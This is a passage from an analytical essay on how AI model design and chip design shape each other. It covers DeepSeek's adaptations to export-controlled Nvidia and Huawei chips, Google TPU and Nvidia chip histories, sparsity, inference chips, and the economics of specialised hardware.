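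This weakens one argument for Gundlach and colleagues' account, that it explains nearly all of the difference between small measured gains and a very large historical one. If the historical gain was much smaller than 22,000, there was less to explain. Their measurements of LSTMs and Transformers don't depend on the historical estimate.

### Better data, later training and tuning to the chip

The total of 3,360 leaves out better training text, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other studies to be worth a factor of 3 or less, and post-training, the stage in which developers teach a trained model to follow instructions or to reason before it answers. Ho's 2026 article gives data much more weight. It cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one and kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Ho also observes that models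 had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by gains that depend on scale.

Estimates that include post-training are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about threefold a year in Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate. One of Gundlach's team has replied to similar objections that the team's paper was meant to explain only the earlier estimate, which stops in 2023 and measures how well models predict text. That is a fair defence, but it leaves open how much of the progress since 2023 depends on scale.

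Some of the omitted gains may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain from mixtures of experts grows with compute, reaching a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations in one and 20 at 10^20 in the other. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant factor of 2. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, works poorly below a certain scale, because a model that never answers correctly is never rewarded. No one has yet measured how this gain changes with scale.

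Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts that the Transformer mattered a great deal and that developers had to correct how they sized models. But Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, guesses that all other improvements to the learning method since 2018 amount to less than a factor of 10 combined. He attributes the rest of the progress to other sources, such as better data, handling longer texts, and tuning software to particular chips. Gains from tuning are limited because a program can't use more than 100% of a chip's speed.

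Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, tuning for 2.5 and better data for 8. Byrnes chose these factors so that they multiply to 600, and did not measure them separately.

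The same post explains how people can count one gain under both hardware and methods. Suppose a company trains at 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips, and communication delays between them lower the figure to 40%. If engineers get it back to 60%, they could call that a 1.5-fold improvement in methods. But anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting the gain twice. A similar problem arises when a new chip supports numbers with fewer bits and engineers have to change the training method before the model can use them. Neither the chip nor the new method would have produced the saving alone, so any split of the credit is arbitrary.

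## Deployed models: design choices made to fit the chips available

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, publishes unusually detailed accounts of how it fits its language models to its chips. Its situation is also close to a natural experiment, because the US government restricted which chips it could buy for reasons unrelated to which AI methods suited those chips. If DeepSeek's models differ from those of companies with unrestricted access, the hardware is therefore a plausible cause.

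### What changed in the H800

US export controls have barred sales of the fastest AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that it could legally sell there until the US extended the ban in 2023. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes two differences between the chips. Nvidia reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which language models don't need. It also cut the bandwidth of NVLink, which connects the eight GPUs in a server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.

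The speed of the arithmetic that matters for AI stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek measured 432 trillion operations per second in training, which they report as 43.73% of the peak. That implies a peak of 988 trillion, which matches the H100's speed in BF16.

Data moved more slowly between servers than within one. Each GPU had its own network card for InfiniBand, a fast type of network, and the card could send 50 gigabytes per second to other servers. NVLink, which connected GPUs in the same server, could send 200 gigabytes per second in one direction. In practice the speeds were about 40 and 160, so a GPU could send data four times as fast to a GPU in its own server as to one in another server.

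### Fitting DeepSeek-V3 to the chip

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Training it took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that uses all of its weights for every token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips.

A model this large has to be split across many chips. One way to do this is tensor parallelism, in which each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix and the chips combine their partial results at every layer. Zhao and colleagues avoided this in training because the H800's NVLink was too slow for it. Instead, they gave different layers to different groups of chips, so the groups exchanged data only where one group's layers ended and the next group's began. They also scheduled the work so that a chip could compute on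 one set of tokens while data for another set was in transit.

Mixture-of-experts layers, which are made up of sub-networks called experts, created a second communication problem. Each of these layers in V3 has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them, plus one more that every token uses. Zhao and colleagues describe an arrangement that spreads the 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. A token whose eight experts are on eight different servers has to cross the InfiniBand network eight times. If several of its experts share a server, the token can cross to that server once and reach the others there through NVLink.

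DeepSeek therefore limited the model to picking each token's experts from at most four servers, even if an expert on a fifth would suit the token better. This halves the traffic between servers in the worst case. With experts picked at random, a token would need 5.3 servers on average, so the typical saving is closer to a quarter. The forwarding also took up as many as 20 of the H800's 132 processor cores during training.

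V3 was also the first large open model to use 8-bit numbers for much of its training. To limit the rounding errors, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor. In tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights, the loss of accuracy compared with BF16 stayed below 0.25%. The H800's matrix units did not support these scaling factors, so the chip had to keep moving partial results to its slower general-purpose units.

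The last major saving is in the KV cache. An ordinary Transformer stores separate keys and values for each of its attention heads. V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers and stores only that. The model learns the compression during training. For each token, V3 stores 576 two-byte numbers in each of its 61 layers, or 70 kilobytes in total. Llama 3.1 405B stores 2,048 such numbers in each of its 126 layers, or 516 kilobytes. A conversation of 128,000 tokens needs 9 gigabytes of cache with V3 and 66 gigabytes with Llama.

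### How communication limits a mixture of experts

Zhao and colleagues estimated how fast V3 could answer if communication were the only limit. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as a list of about 7,000 numbers, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Over a 50-gigabyte link, the exchange takes

(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 billion bytes per second = 120.96 microseconds

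As in training, the system alternates between two sets of tokens. In the best case, the computation adds no time, and each layer takes as long as two exchanges, or 241.92 microseconds. With 61 layers, a token takes 14.76 milliseconds, so each user gets about 67 tokens per second.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system connects 72 GPUs with links of 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. At that speed, exchanging data between GPUs takes 6.72 microseconds and generating a token takes 0.82 milliseconds, or about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures are theoretical best cases. In long conversations, attention usually takes more time than communication, so faster links would help less than the 18-fold difference suggests.

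The calculation shows how much a mixture of experts depends on links between chips, but it doesn't measure the effect of export controls on the H800. The 50-gigabyte limit comes from the network card, which the controls did not slow down. A cluster of H100s with the same cards would have the same limit of 67 tokens per second. The controls matter here because they also barred DeepSeek from buying newer systems such as the NVL72.

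DeepSeek worked around part of the limit by changing the model. V3 has a small extra layer that predicts the token after next, and the full model then checks the prediction. The full model accepts 80% to 90% of these predictions, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

### LogFMT, a number format that the chip ruled out

Experts send their results back in 16-bit numbers because 8-bit formats lose too much accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tried to shrink this traffic with a format they designed, LogFMT. It computes the logarithm of each number's magnitude in a block of 128 and divides the range between the smallest and largest logarithm into equal steps. It stores the nearest step for each number. In the 8-bit version, one bit holds the sign and the other seven encode either zero or one of 127 steps. Because the range is set for each block, the steps are finer in blocks whose numbers are similar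 in magnitude.

In tests on models with about 7 billion weights, 8-bit LogFMT was more accurate than both standard FP8 formats, and the 10-bit version was about as good as BF16. But the H800's matrix units can't calculate with LogFMT numbers, so the chip has to convert them first. The conversion needs logarithms and exponentials, which GPUs compute slowly, and it uses up registers, the chip's fastest storage. Combining the conversion with the communication step added 50% to 100% overhead, and DeepSeek dropped the format.

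Returning results in 8 bits would cut the traffic from three bytes per number to two, saving roughly a third of the time. If the conversion adds 50% to that shorter time, the saving is gone, and if it adds 100%, the exchange takes about a third longer than before.

This is direct evidence that hardware led designers to reject a method that had performed well. It also nearly passes the ranking test. LogFMT is more accurate than FP8 for the same number of bits, and a chip with a circuit for the conversion could have made it the better choice overall. Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers for such a circuit, but nobody has built one, so the reversal in ranking is still a prediction. It also concerns one component of a model rather than a whole approach to AI. Export controls did not cause the rejection, because the H100 has the same weakness as the H800.

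### When links are fast enough

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a general condition for when a chip can communicate while it computes, so that communication adds no time.

An expert multiplies its input by three weight matrices. If a token is a list of h numbers and the expert has width d, each matrix has h × d weights and takes 2hd operations, so the total is 6hd. The token arrives as h numbers of one byte and returns as h numbers of two bytes, which makes 3h bytes. On a chip that does C operations per second and has a link of B bytes per second, the communication finishes no later than the computation if

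3h/B ≤ 6hd/C

which simplifies to

C/B ≤ 2d

The length of the token's list cancels out, so the limit depends only on the expert's width, d. In V4-Pro, d is 3,072 and the limit is 6,144 operations per byte, so each gigabyte per second of link bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. The table applies this condition to the H800 and H100, using their peak FP8 speed and one-way bandwidth.

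| Chip and link | Operations per second (trillion) | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Operations per byte | Within V4-Pro's limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 or H100, between servers | 1,979 | 50 | 39,580 | no |
| H800, inside a server | 1,979 | 200 | 9,895 | no |
| H100, inside a server | 1,979 | 450 | 4,398 | yes |

For a model like V4-Pro, the cut to NVLink would move the chip from below the limit to above it. Real programs rarely reach peak arithmetic speed, so a chip somewhat above the limit may still work well enough.

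DeepSeek's engineers also wrote a kernel that processes the experts in small groups, so the chip can work on one group while data for the next arrives. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the overlap, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. *DeepSeek-V4* advises chip makers to aim for the balance point, because extra bandwidth beyond it brings little benefit. But a model designer can shift the balance point by changing the experts. The experts in V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released later in 2026, have a width of 2,304. This lowers the limit to 4,608, so the same chip needs a third more bandwidth to hide the communication.

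### Compressing attention and avoiding slow operations

V4 can process texts of a million tokens, for which ordinary attention would need an enormous cache. Most of its layers alternate between two kinds of compressed attention. The first merges every four tokens into one cache entry, scores the entries with a search step that takes little compute, and reads only the highest-scoring ones. At a million tokens, V4-Pro reads 1,024 of the 250,000 entries. The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, about 7,800 at a million tokens. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as the previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much cache.

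*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek then reduced the long-range cache to 890 bytes per token, a quarter of V4-Flash's, so the cache for a million tokens fits in less than a gigabyte. The model has 40 layers but only four long-range caches. Three groups of six layers each share one cache, which has an entry for every two tokens, and the last 20 layers share the fourth, which has an entry for every token. That makes 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token. Each entry holds 512 numbers for attention and 128 for the search step. At four bits per number, plus scaling factors, an entry takes 356 bytes, so 2.5 entries take 890.

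DeepSeek chose different 4-bit formats for the two parts of an entry. The chip can calculate directly with the 128 search numbers, so the hardware must support their format. DeepSeek used the industry standard MXFP4 for them because it works on the most kinds of chip, although other formats were more accurate in its tests. As with LogFMT, DeepSeek gave up accuracy where the chip had no fast way to use the better format. The chip converts the 512 attention numbers to a larger format before using them, so DeepSeek could store them in a more accurate 4-bit format.

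Another change in V4.1-Flash reduces memory traffic. Between layers, V4 carries four lists of numbers for each token, and each layer first mixes them in proportions calculated from those same lists. The chip therefore has to read the lists twice, first to calculate the proportions and then to mix the lists. V4.1-Flash uses the proportions from the previous layer, so a kernel can do the calculation and the mixing in one pass. This halves the memory traffic of the original program, with a negligible loss of quality.

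*DeepSeek-V4* also proposes replacing SwiGLU, the activation function inside each expert, because the matrix units can stall while slower parts of the chip compute the exponentials and division it needs. The replacement would use neither operation, but V4.1-Flash still uses SwiGLU.

### Moving to Huawei's chips

DeepSeek is also adapting its models to Huawei's Ascend chips. Public statements are much clearer about running models on these chips than about training them. Huawei said at V4's launch that all its Ascend supernodes, groups of chips joined by fast links, could run the new models. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reports that Huawei also said DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips.

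Other evidence suggests that it had. The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* quotes a senior US official as saying in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Blackwell chips. The official would not explain how the government knew. In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* supplied technical evidence. The order in which a GPU fills in a network's random starting weights depends on how many processor cores the GPU has. Some weights hardly change in training, so a published model can still contain traces of the original pattern. The traces in V3 match Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. Those in V4-Flash match the B200 or B300, and those in V4-Pro match the GB200 or GB300, all of which are Blackwell chips.

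The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* adds that, in a test, a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 rows of weights chosen from V4-Flash, while an H100 could not reproduce them. This is strong evidence about the chip that created the starting weights, but DeepSeek could have moved the training to other chips afterwards, so it is compatible with Huawei's statement. The traces also don't show where the Blackwell chips were, and DeepSeek may have rented them abroad.

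In a separate project, a team from Huawei and several Shenzhen institutions adjusted all of V4-Pro's weights in post-training on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The claim comes from the Shenzhen government, which did not list DeepSeek as a partner. Post-training a finished model takes far less computation than training one from scratch.

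Limited chip supply has also held DeepSeek back. The company said in April that V4-Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". According to Baptista, a Reuters reporter, DeepSeek expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes were in wide use in the second half of the year. The US had approved exports of Nvidia's H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, but The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reports that disagreements over terms in both countries were holding up shipments.

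In September, DeepSeek released versions of its main kernel libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips, including those for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. DeepSeek said it had worked with Huawei on a supernode of 128 Ascend 950 chips, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026). Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as an exchange in which Huawei gets a leading laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek gets computing power it cannot buy elsewhere. They predict that DeepSeek will mainly use Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

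According to press reports, DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's industry sources, and Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) gives the year. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors to expect the first training chips from Huawei as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. These are probably the 950DT, which TrendForce describes as the training version, due by the end of the year. The 950PR is mainly for inference.

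The Ascend 950 has more link bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than the H800. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) lists the 950DT's link bandwidth as 2 trillion bytes per second. To exceed V4-Pro's limit of 6,144 operations per byte, the chip would have to do more than 12 quadrillion operations per second, about seven times the listed FP4 speed of the 950PR. If the bandwidth figure counts both directions, the required speed is still about three and a half times the listed one. Communication inside a supernode should therefore be less of a problem than it was on the H800, but DeepSeek needs more chips because each one does arithmetic more slowly.

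### What the export controls changed

The clearest effect of the controls on V3 was the decision to avoid tensor parallelism in training, which Zhao and colleagues attribute directly to the H800's slow NVLink. They still used it for some inference, where it shortens the wait for each token. Avoiding it changed how the model was divided among chips but left the model's mathematics unchanged.

The four-server limit did change the model, but the case that the controls led to the limit is weaker. DeepSeek designed it around the H800, whose links inside a server are four times as fast as its links between servers. On an H100 with the same network cards, they are nine times as fast, which is an even stronger reason to send each token to only a few servers. DeepSeek removed the limit in V4, after redesigning how it divides the work. New hardware may have helped, at least for V4-Pro, since Nvidia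 sells the GB200 in systems that connect 72 GPUs by NVLink, but *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't give that reason.

Slow links can't explain the 8-bit training or the smaller cache, because the H800 matched the H100 in arithmetic speed and main memory. A shortage of chips might explain them, since a company with few chips has more to gain from every saving. DeepSeek built V3's network to connect up to 16,384 GPUs but installed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints". Yet Alibaba faced the same export controls, and its Qwen2.5-72B, also from 2024, was a dense model with a cache almost five times as large per token as V3's.

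Companies with unrestricted chips also worked on most of these ideas, often earlier. Google researchers developed grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and Meta used it to shrink Llama's cache. V3's method of guessing an extra token builds on work at Meta, and V4.1-Flash's way of processing prompts builds on YOCO, a 2024 design from Microsoft. Nvidia's software supported 8-bit training before DeepSeek used it. Meta switched to mixtures of experts and 8-bit training with Llama 4 in 2025. Meta may have been following DeepSeek, but it had no export controls to work around, so the techniques must have looked worthwhile on unrestricted chips too.

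V4 makes the natural experiment harder to interpret. If DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips, it compressed the model's cache much further after getting better hardware. That would suggest that the resources needed to process long texts mattered more than the H800's weaknesses. But DeepSeek was still short of chips for serving its models, so scarcity could also have been a reason.

The H800 was also too similar to the H100 to test whether different hardware would favour a fundamentally different method. It had the same matrix units and ran the same kernels, and DeepSeek kept the Transformer. Ascend chips differ more, so a change of design in V5 would be more informative. Existing designs would still have an advantage, because DeepSeek has already written Ascend kernels for them.

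## Deployed chips: how hardware was changed to fit the models

A company can change a model to suit its chips within months, as DeepSeek did, but changing a chip to suit a model takes years. Chip designers therefore have to guess what people will be running by the time the chip is in use. Google and Nvidia have published enough about their chips to date each design change and rule out models that came too late to have prompted it.

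### Google's TPUs and their workload

In 2013, Google projected that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip Google built in response, the first TPU, which took 15 months from design to deployment. It could run trained networks but not train them, and its main part was a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers for 8-bit integers. To save time, the team left out circuits for skipping zero weights.

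Google has counted several times how much of its TPU capacity each type of network uses. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, put the figures side by side:

| Type of network | July 2016, inference | April 2019, training and inference | February 2020, inference | October 2022, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptrons and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
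| Recurrent networks, mainly LSTMs | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformers | none listed | 21% | 28% | 57% |

Multilayer perceptrons are plain networks in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Large language models made up 31 percentage points of the 57% for Transformers in 2022, and BERT, an earlier Google model for analysing text, made up the other 26.

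Recurrent networks probably declined less abruptly than it appears from the table. Their share of inference was 29% in both 2016 and 2020, and the 2% is for training alone. Companies keep running old models after they stop training new ones. The Transformer's rise is clearer, since its share of inference went from zero to 28% less than three years after it was published.

The first TPU was not especially well suited to its workload. To reach its peak speed, it had to do about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps per byte of weights read from memory (its ridge point). Google's two main LSTMs did 64 and 96 per byte and its two main perceptrons 168 and 200, so memory limited them to between 5% and 15% of peak speed. Only the convolutional networks, 5% of the workload, did enough steps per byte to reach the peak. Larger batches would have helped the other networks, but would have delayed answers that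 the developers wanted quickly. Academic chip designers had also concentrated on convolutional networks, perhaps because these were prominent in contests such as ImageNet. All nine papers on neural-network accelerators at a leading 2016 conference dealt with them.

Later TPUs changed with the workload. From 2017 they could also train networks, and the number of chips joined by direct links grew from 256 to 1,024, then to 4,096 in TPU v4. One lesson in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) is that some inference tasks need floating-point arithmetic, which the first TPU lacked.

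Google also added circuits for table lookups, which matrix units handle badly. Recommendation models, which choose advertisements and videos, look up rows in tables of up to about 100 gigabytes. A lookup involves almost no arithmetic, and the rows are scattered across memory. Since 2017, TPUs have had separate units for these lookups, called SparseCores. In TPU v4 they take up 5% of the chip's area and make recommendation models five to seven times as fast. These models made up a quarter of the workload, which was enough to justify the extra circuits, even though Hooker expected designers to optimise above all for matrix multiplication.

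Google began designing TPU v4 two years before OpenAI published GPT-3, so it could not have designed the chip for today's language models. The chip still suited them. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, ran at 57.8% of peak speed for 50 days of training. Jouppi and colleagues credit the chip's flexible, balanced design, and say that special circuits for recurrent networks would have been of little use once those networks lost popularity. The Transformer's structure also helped, because it consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which TPUs were built to do quickly from the start.

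### Nvidia's chips from 2017 to 2026

Nvidia's changes mostly made matrix multiplication faster, often by using fewer bits per number. The speeds below are in trillions of operations per second and leave out any gain from skipping zeros.

| Year | Chip | Main change for AI | Speed with 16 bits | Speed with the fewest bits for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | V100 | Matrix units | 125 | 125 (16 bits) |
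| 2020 | A100 | 2:4 sparsity | 312 | 312 (16 bits) |
| 2022 | H100 | 8-bit floating point | 989 | 1,979 (8 bits) |
| 2024 | GB200 (Blackwell) | Block-scaled 4-bit formats, 72-GPU racks | 2,500 | 10,000 (4 bits) |
| 2026 | Rubin | Revised sparsity, faster links | 4,000 | 35,000 (4 bits) |

The top speed rose 280-fold from the V100 to Rubin. At 16 bits it rose 32-fold, and only models that still work well with 4-bit numbers can use the remaining factor of almost nine.

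Nvidia announced the V100 in May 2017, a month before Google researchers published the Transformer, so the chip's matrix units, which multiply 4-by-4 blocks of numbers, must have been a response to convolutional and recurrent networks. The H100 was the first Nvidia chip with a feature named after the Transformer. Its Transformer Engine switches between 8-bit and 16-bit numbers and rescales each matrix to fit its values into the narrow 8-bit range. Despite the name, it speeds up matrix multiplication in any network.

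With 4 bits, one scale for a whole matrix is too coarse. The format can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so if the matrix had a single large value, most of the others would be rounded to zero. Block-scaled formats give each small group of numbers its own scale. In MXFP4, an industry standard from 2023, 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 numbers share a scale that can take values in between. Suppose the largest number in a block is 10. With a scale of 2, MXFP4 has to store it as 8 or 12, since 5 isn't one of the available magnitudes. NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.625 and store it as 6 × 1.625, or 9.75. The extra accuracy requires more storage. Including the scales, NVFP4 uses an average of 4.5 bits per number, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

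Blackwell's matrix units apply these scales themselves, which the H800s used to train DeepSeek-V3 could not do. But Nvidia announced Blackwell nine months before DeepSeek released V3, so Nvidia had designed this feature before DeepSeek described the problem.

Blackwell also extended Nvidia's fast links from eight GPUs to a rack of 72, which particularly helps mixtures of experts. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Rubin's links carry 3.6 trillion bytes per second per GPU, but Rubin is less well balanced for these models than Blackwell. DeepSeek-V4-Pro can fully overlap communication with computation if the chip can do no more than 6,144 operations in the time its links take to send one byte. With 8-bit numbers, Blackwell's GB200 does about 5,600, but Rubin does about 9,700, because its 8-bit arithmetic is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell's while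 its links are only twice as fast. Verdict reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell to train a mixture of experts, though faster 4-bit arithmetic alone could account for most of that reduction.

Nvidia made at least one change specifically for attention. In the B300, a revised Blackwell chip from 2025, it doubled the speed of exponentials, which had fallen behind matrix multiplication.

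Rubin is now in mass production. An Nvidia executive said on December 1 that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*).

### 2:4 sparsity, a feature that few models used

The A100 could run some pruned networks at twice the normal peak speed. In these networks, at least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. Software stores the other two, each with a 2-bit label for its position. For example, if the weights are 0.1, −0.9, 0.4 and 0, pruning sets the 0.1 to zero, leaving −0.9 in the second position and 0.4 in the third. The matrix unit reads the labels, picks out the second and third inputs, and does two multiplications instead of four. Every group takes the same amount of work, so parts of the chip don't have to wait for each other, as they would if the zeros were scattered at random.

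Pruning reduces memory use less than it reduces arithmetic. A group of four 16-bit weights takes 64 bits before pruning and 36 after. Memory limits the speed of decoding, so pruning can make decoding at most 1.8 times as fast. With 4-bit weights, the group shrinks only from 16 bits to 12, and the limit is 1.3 times.

Large language models made little use of the feature. Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 came out four years after the A100, and neither has weights in the 2:4 pattern. Quality was one obstacle, since 2:4 pruning clearly lowered LLaMA 2's scores in Mozaffari's tests. Developers also had a better way to double their speed, since going from 16 bits to 8 reduced DeepSeek's accuracy very little. Mixtures of experts were another alternative, because they skip whole matrices and so save arithmetic without a special circuit.

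Nvidia revised its 2:4 sparsity feature for Rubin. According to ServeTheHome, the company claims that most models can now use it without changes or retraining, and that operators can turn it on with a single setting. Nvidia's benchmark results show little loss of accuracy, but the company chose the examples. Rubin can also drop the less important tokens during attention, which Nvidia says makes the softmax and the multiplication after it about twice as fast. DeepSeek's models were already skipping tokens in software.

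For six years, the leading chip company sold chips that could run pruned networks at double speed, but developers still mostly used dense ones. Hardware support can't make a method succeed if developers can get the same saving another way with less damage to quality.

### Chips for producing tokens

Arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits decode, so a chip that is ideal for one wastes resources on the other. Nvidia now sells a separate machine for part of decode, the Groq 3 LPX, based on technology it licensed from the start-up Groq in late 2025. According to NVIDIA (2026), a rack has 256 chips that keep their data in on-chip memory. Together they hold 128 gigabytes, read 40 quadrillion bytes per second and do 315 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second.

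That gives the LPX a ridge point of about 8 operations per byte, compared with 911 for Rubin in the same format. Multiplying a matrix of 8-bit weights by a single vector takes two operations per byte, so this step can use a quarter of the LPX's arithmetic speed but only about 0.2% of Rubin's. Processing four conversations together is enough to reach the LPX's full arithmetic speed, while Rubin needs 456.

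The drawback is that a whole LPX rack holds less than half as much data as one Rubin GPU. At 4 bits each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights would take up 800 gigabytes and need seven racks. Nvidia therefore splits the work on each token. Rubin GPUs process the prompt, store the KV cache and compute attention, while the LPX computes the feed-forward layers, including the experts. The two exchange data at every layer. Nvidia claims up to 35 times as much output per megawatt for models with a trillion weights, but the advantage is largest when each user wants very fast answers, which requires small batches.

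AMD (2026) announced a similar division of work with Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a silicon wafer. AMD's GPUs process the prompts and Cerebras's chips produce the output tokens. Companies can also drop specialised designs quickly. Nvidia announced a chip for long prompts, the CPX, in September 2025 and shelved it within months, according to a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

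### Chips for one architecture or one model

The start-up Etched committed most explicitly to the Transformer. In 2024, it said it was building the architecture into the hardware of a chip called Sohu, which could not run convolutional networks, LSTMs or the recommendation models behind Instagram's advertisements. Etched promised more than 500,000 tokens per second on a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

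Etched, the company that most openly planned to rule out methods other than the Transformer, now advertises that it supports one. In June 2026, Etched (2026) announced a working chip and more than $1 billion in customer contracts, and listed Mamba, a state-space model, among the models running on its systems. It did not say how fast Mamba runs, or whether it had redesigned the chip to support it. *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company was worth $10.3 billion by August, after an investment from the memory maker SK Hynix.

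Taalas, a Toronto start-up, goes much further and builds a single model into each chip. Its HC1, from February 2026, contains Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. aicentral's *Hardwired* explains that one transistor stores four bits of a weight and does the multiplication, so the chip never has to load the weights. A small rewritable memory holds the KV cache and adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model. Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, compared with 1,900 on Cerebras's chip. To match Taalas's speed, an ordinary chip would have to read 68 trillion bytes of 4-bit weights per second, three and a half times what Rubin's memory can deliver.

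But the HC1's 8 billion weights fill a chip of 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that standard manufacturing allows. At that density, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need 200 chips. The model built into the HC1 was also 19 months old when the chip appeared. Taalas expects to do better in future. *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that adapting the chip to a new model means changing only two metal layers, which takes about two months. In August, AMD (2026) agreed to buy Taalas and said it would combine the technology with its own GPUs.

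### How long a workload has to last

A chip costs the same to design whether the company makes a thousand or a million. A design cost of $50 million, in the middle of the range Hooker gives, adds $10,000 to the price of each chip in a run of 5,000 but only $50 in a run of a million. Among recent projects, Taalas spent about $30 million, the bottom of Hooker's range, with a team of 24, while Etched has raised $800 million and employs more than 400 people.

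Changing hardware also takes time. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) estimates that hardware development takes two to three years, though OpenAI says it halved the usual time for its Jalapeño chip, according to *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026). If a chip needs three years of use to repay its cost, its designers have to predict the workload five or six years ahead. A company that started designing a chip for LSTMs in 2017 would have had it ready by about 2020, and by late 2022 recurrent networks had fallen to 2% of training on Google's newest TPUs.

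Programmable chips carry less of this risk. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that customers renewing rentals of Nvidia's 2022 Hopper chips have agreed to pay up to twice the original price. A chip shortage explains much of the increase, but customers would not pay these prices for chips that could run only models from 2022.

Slower progress in general-purpose chips makes specialisation more attractive. Suppose a specialised chip starts out ten times as fast as a general one. If general chips improve by 50% a year, they catch up in less than six years, but at 10% a year they take 24.

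Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that the shift to specialised chips reinforces itself. For decades, everyone who bought a general-purpose processor helped to pay for the next one. When users with large, regular workloads move to specialised chips, less money goes into developing general-purpose processors. Those processors then improve more slowly, which gives more users a reason to switch. Some users remain because no specialised chip suits their work or because their market is too small to pay for one, and they get slower progress than they would have had.

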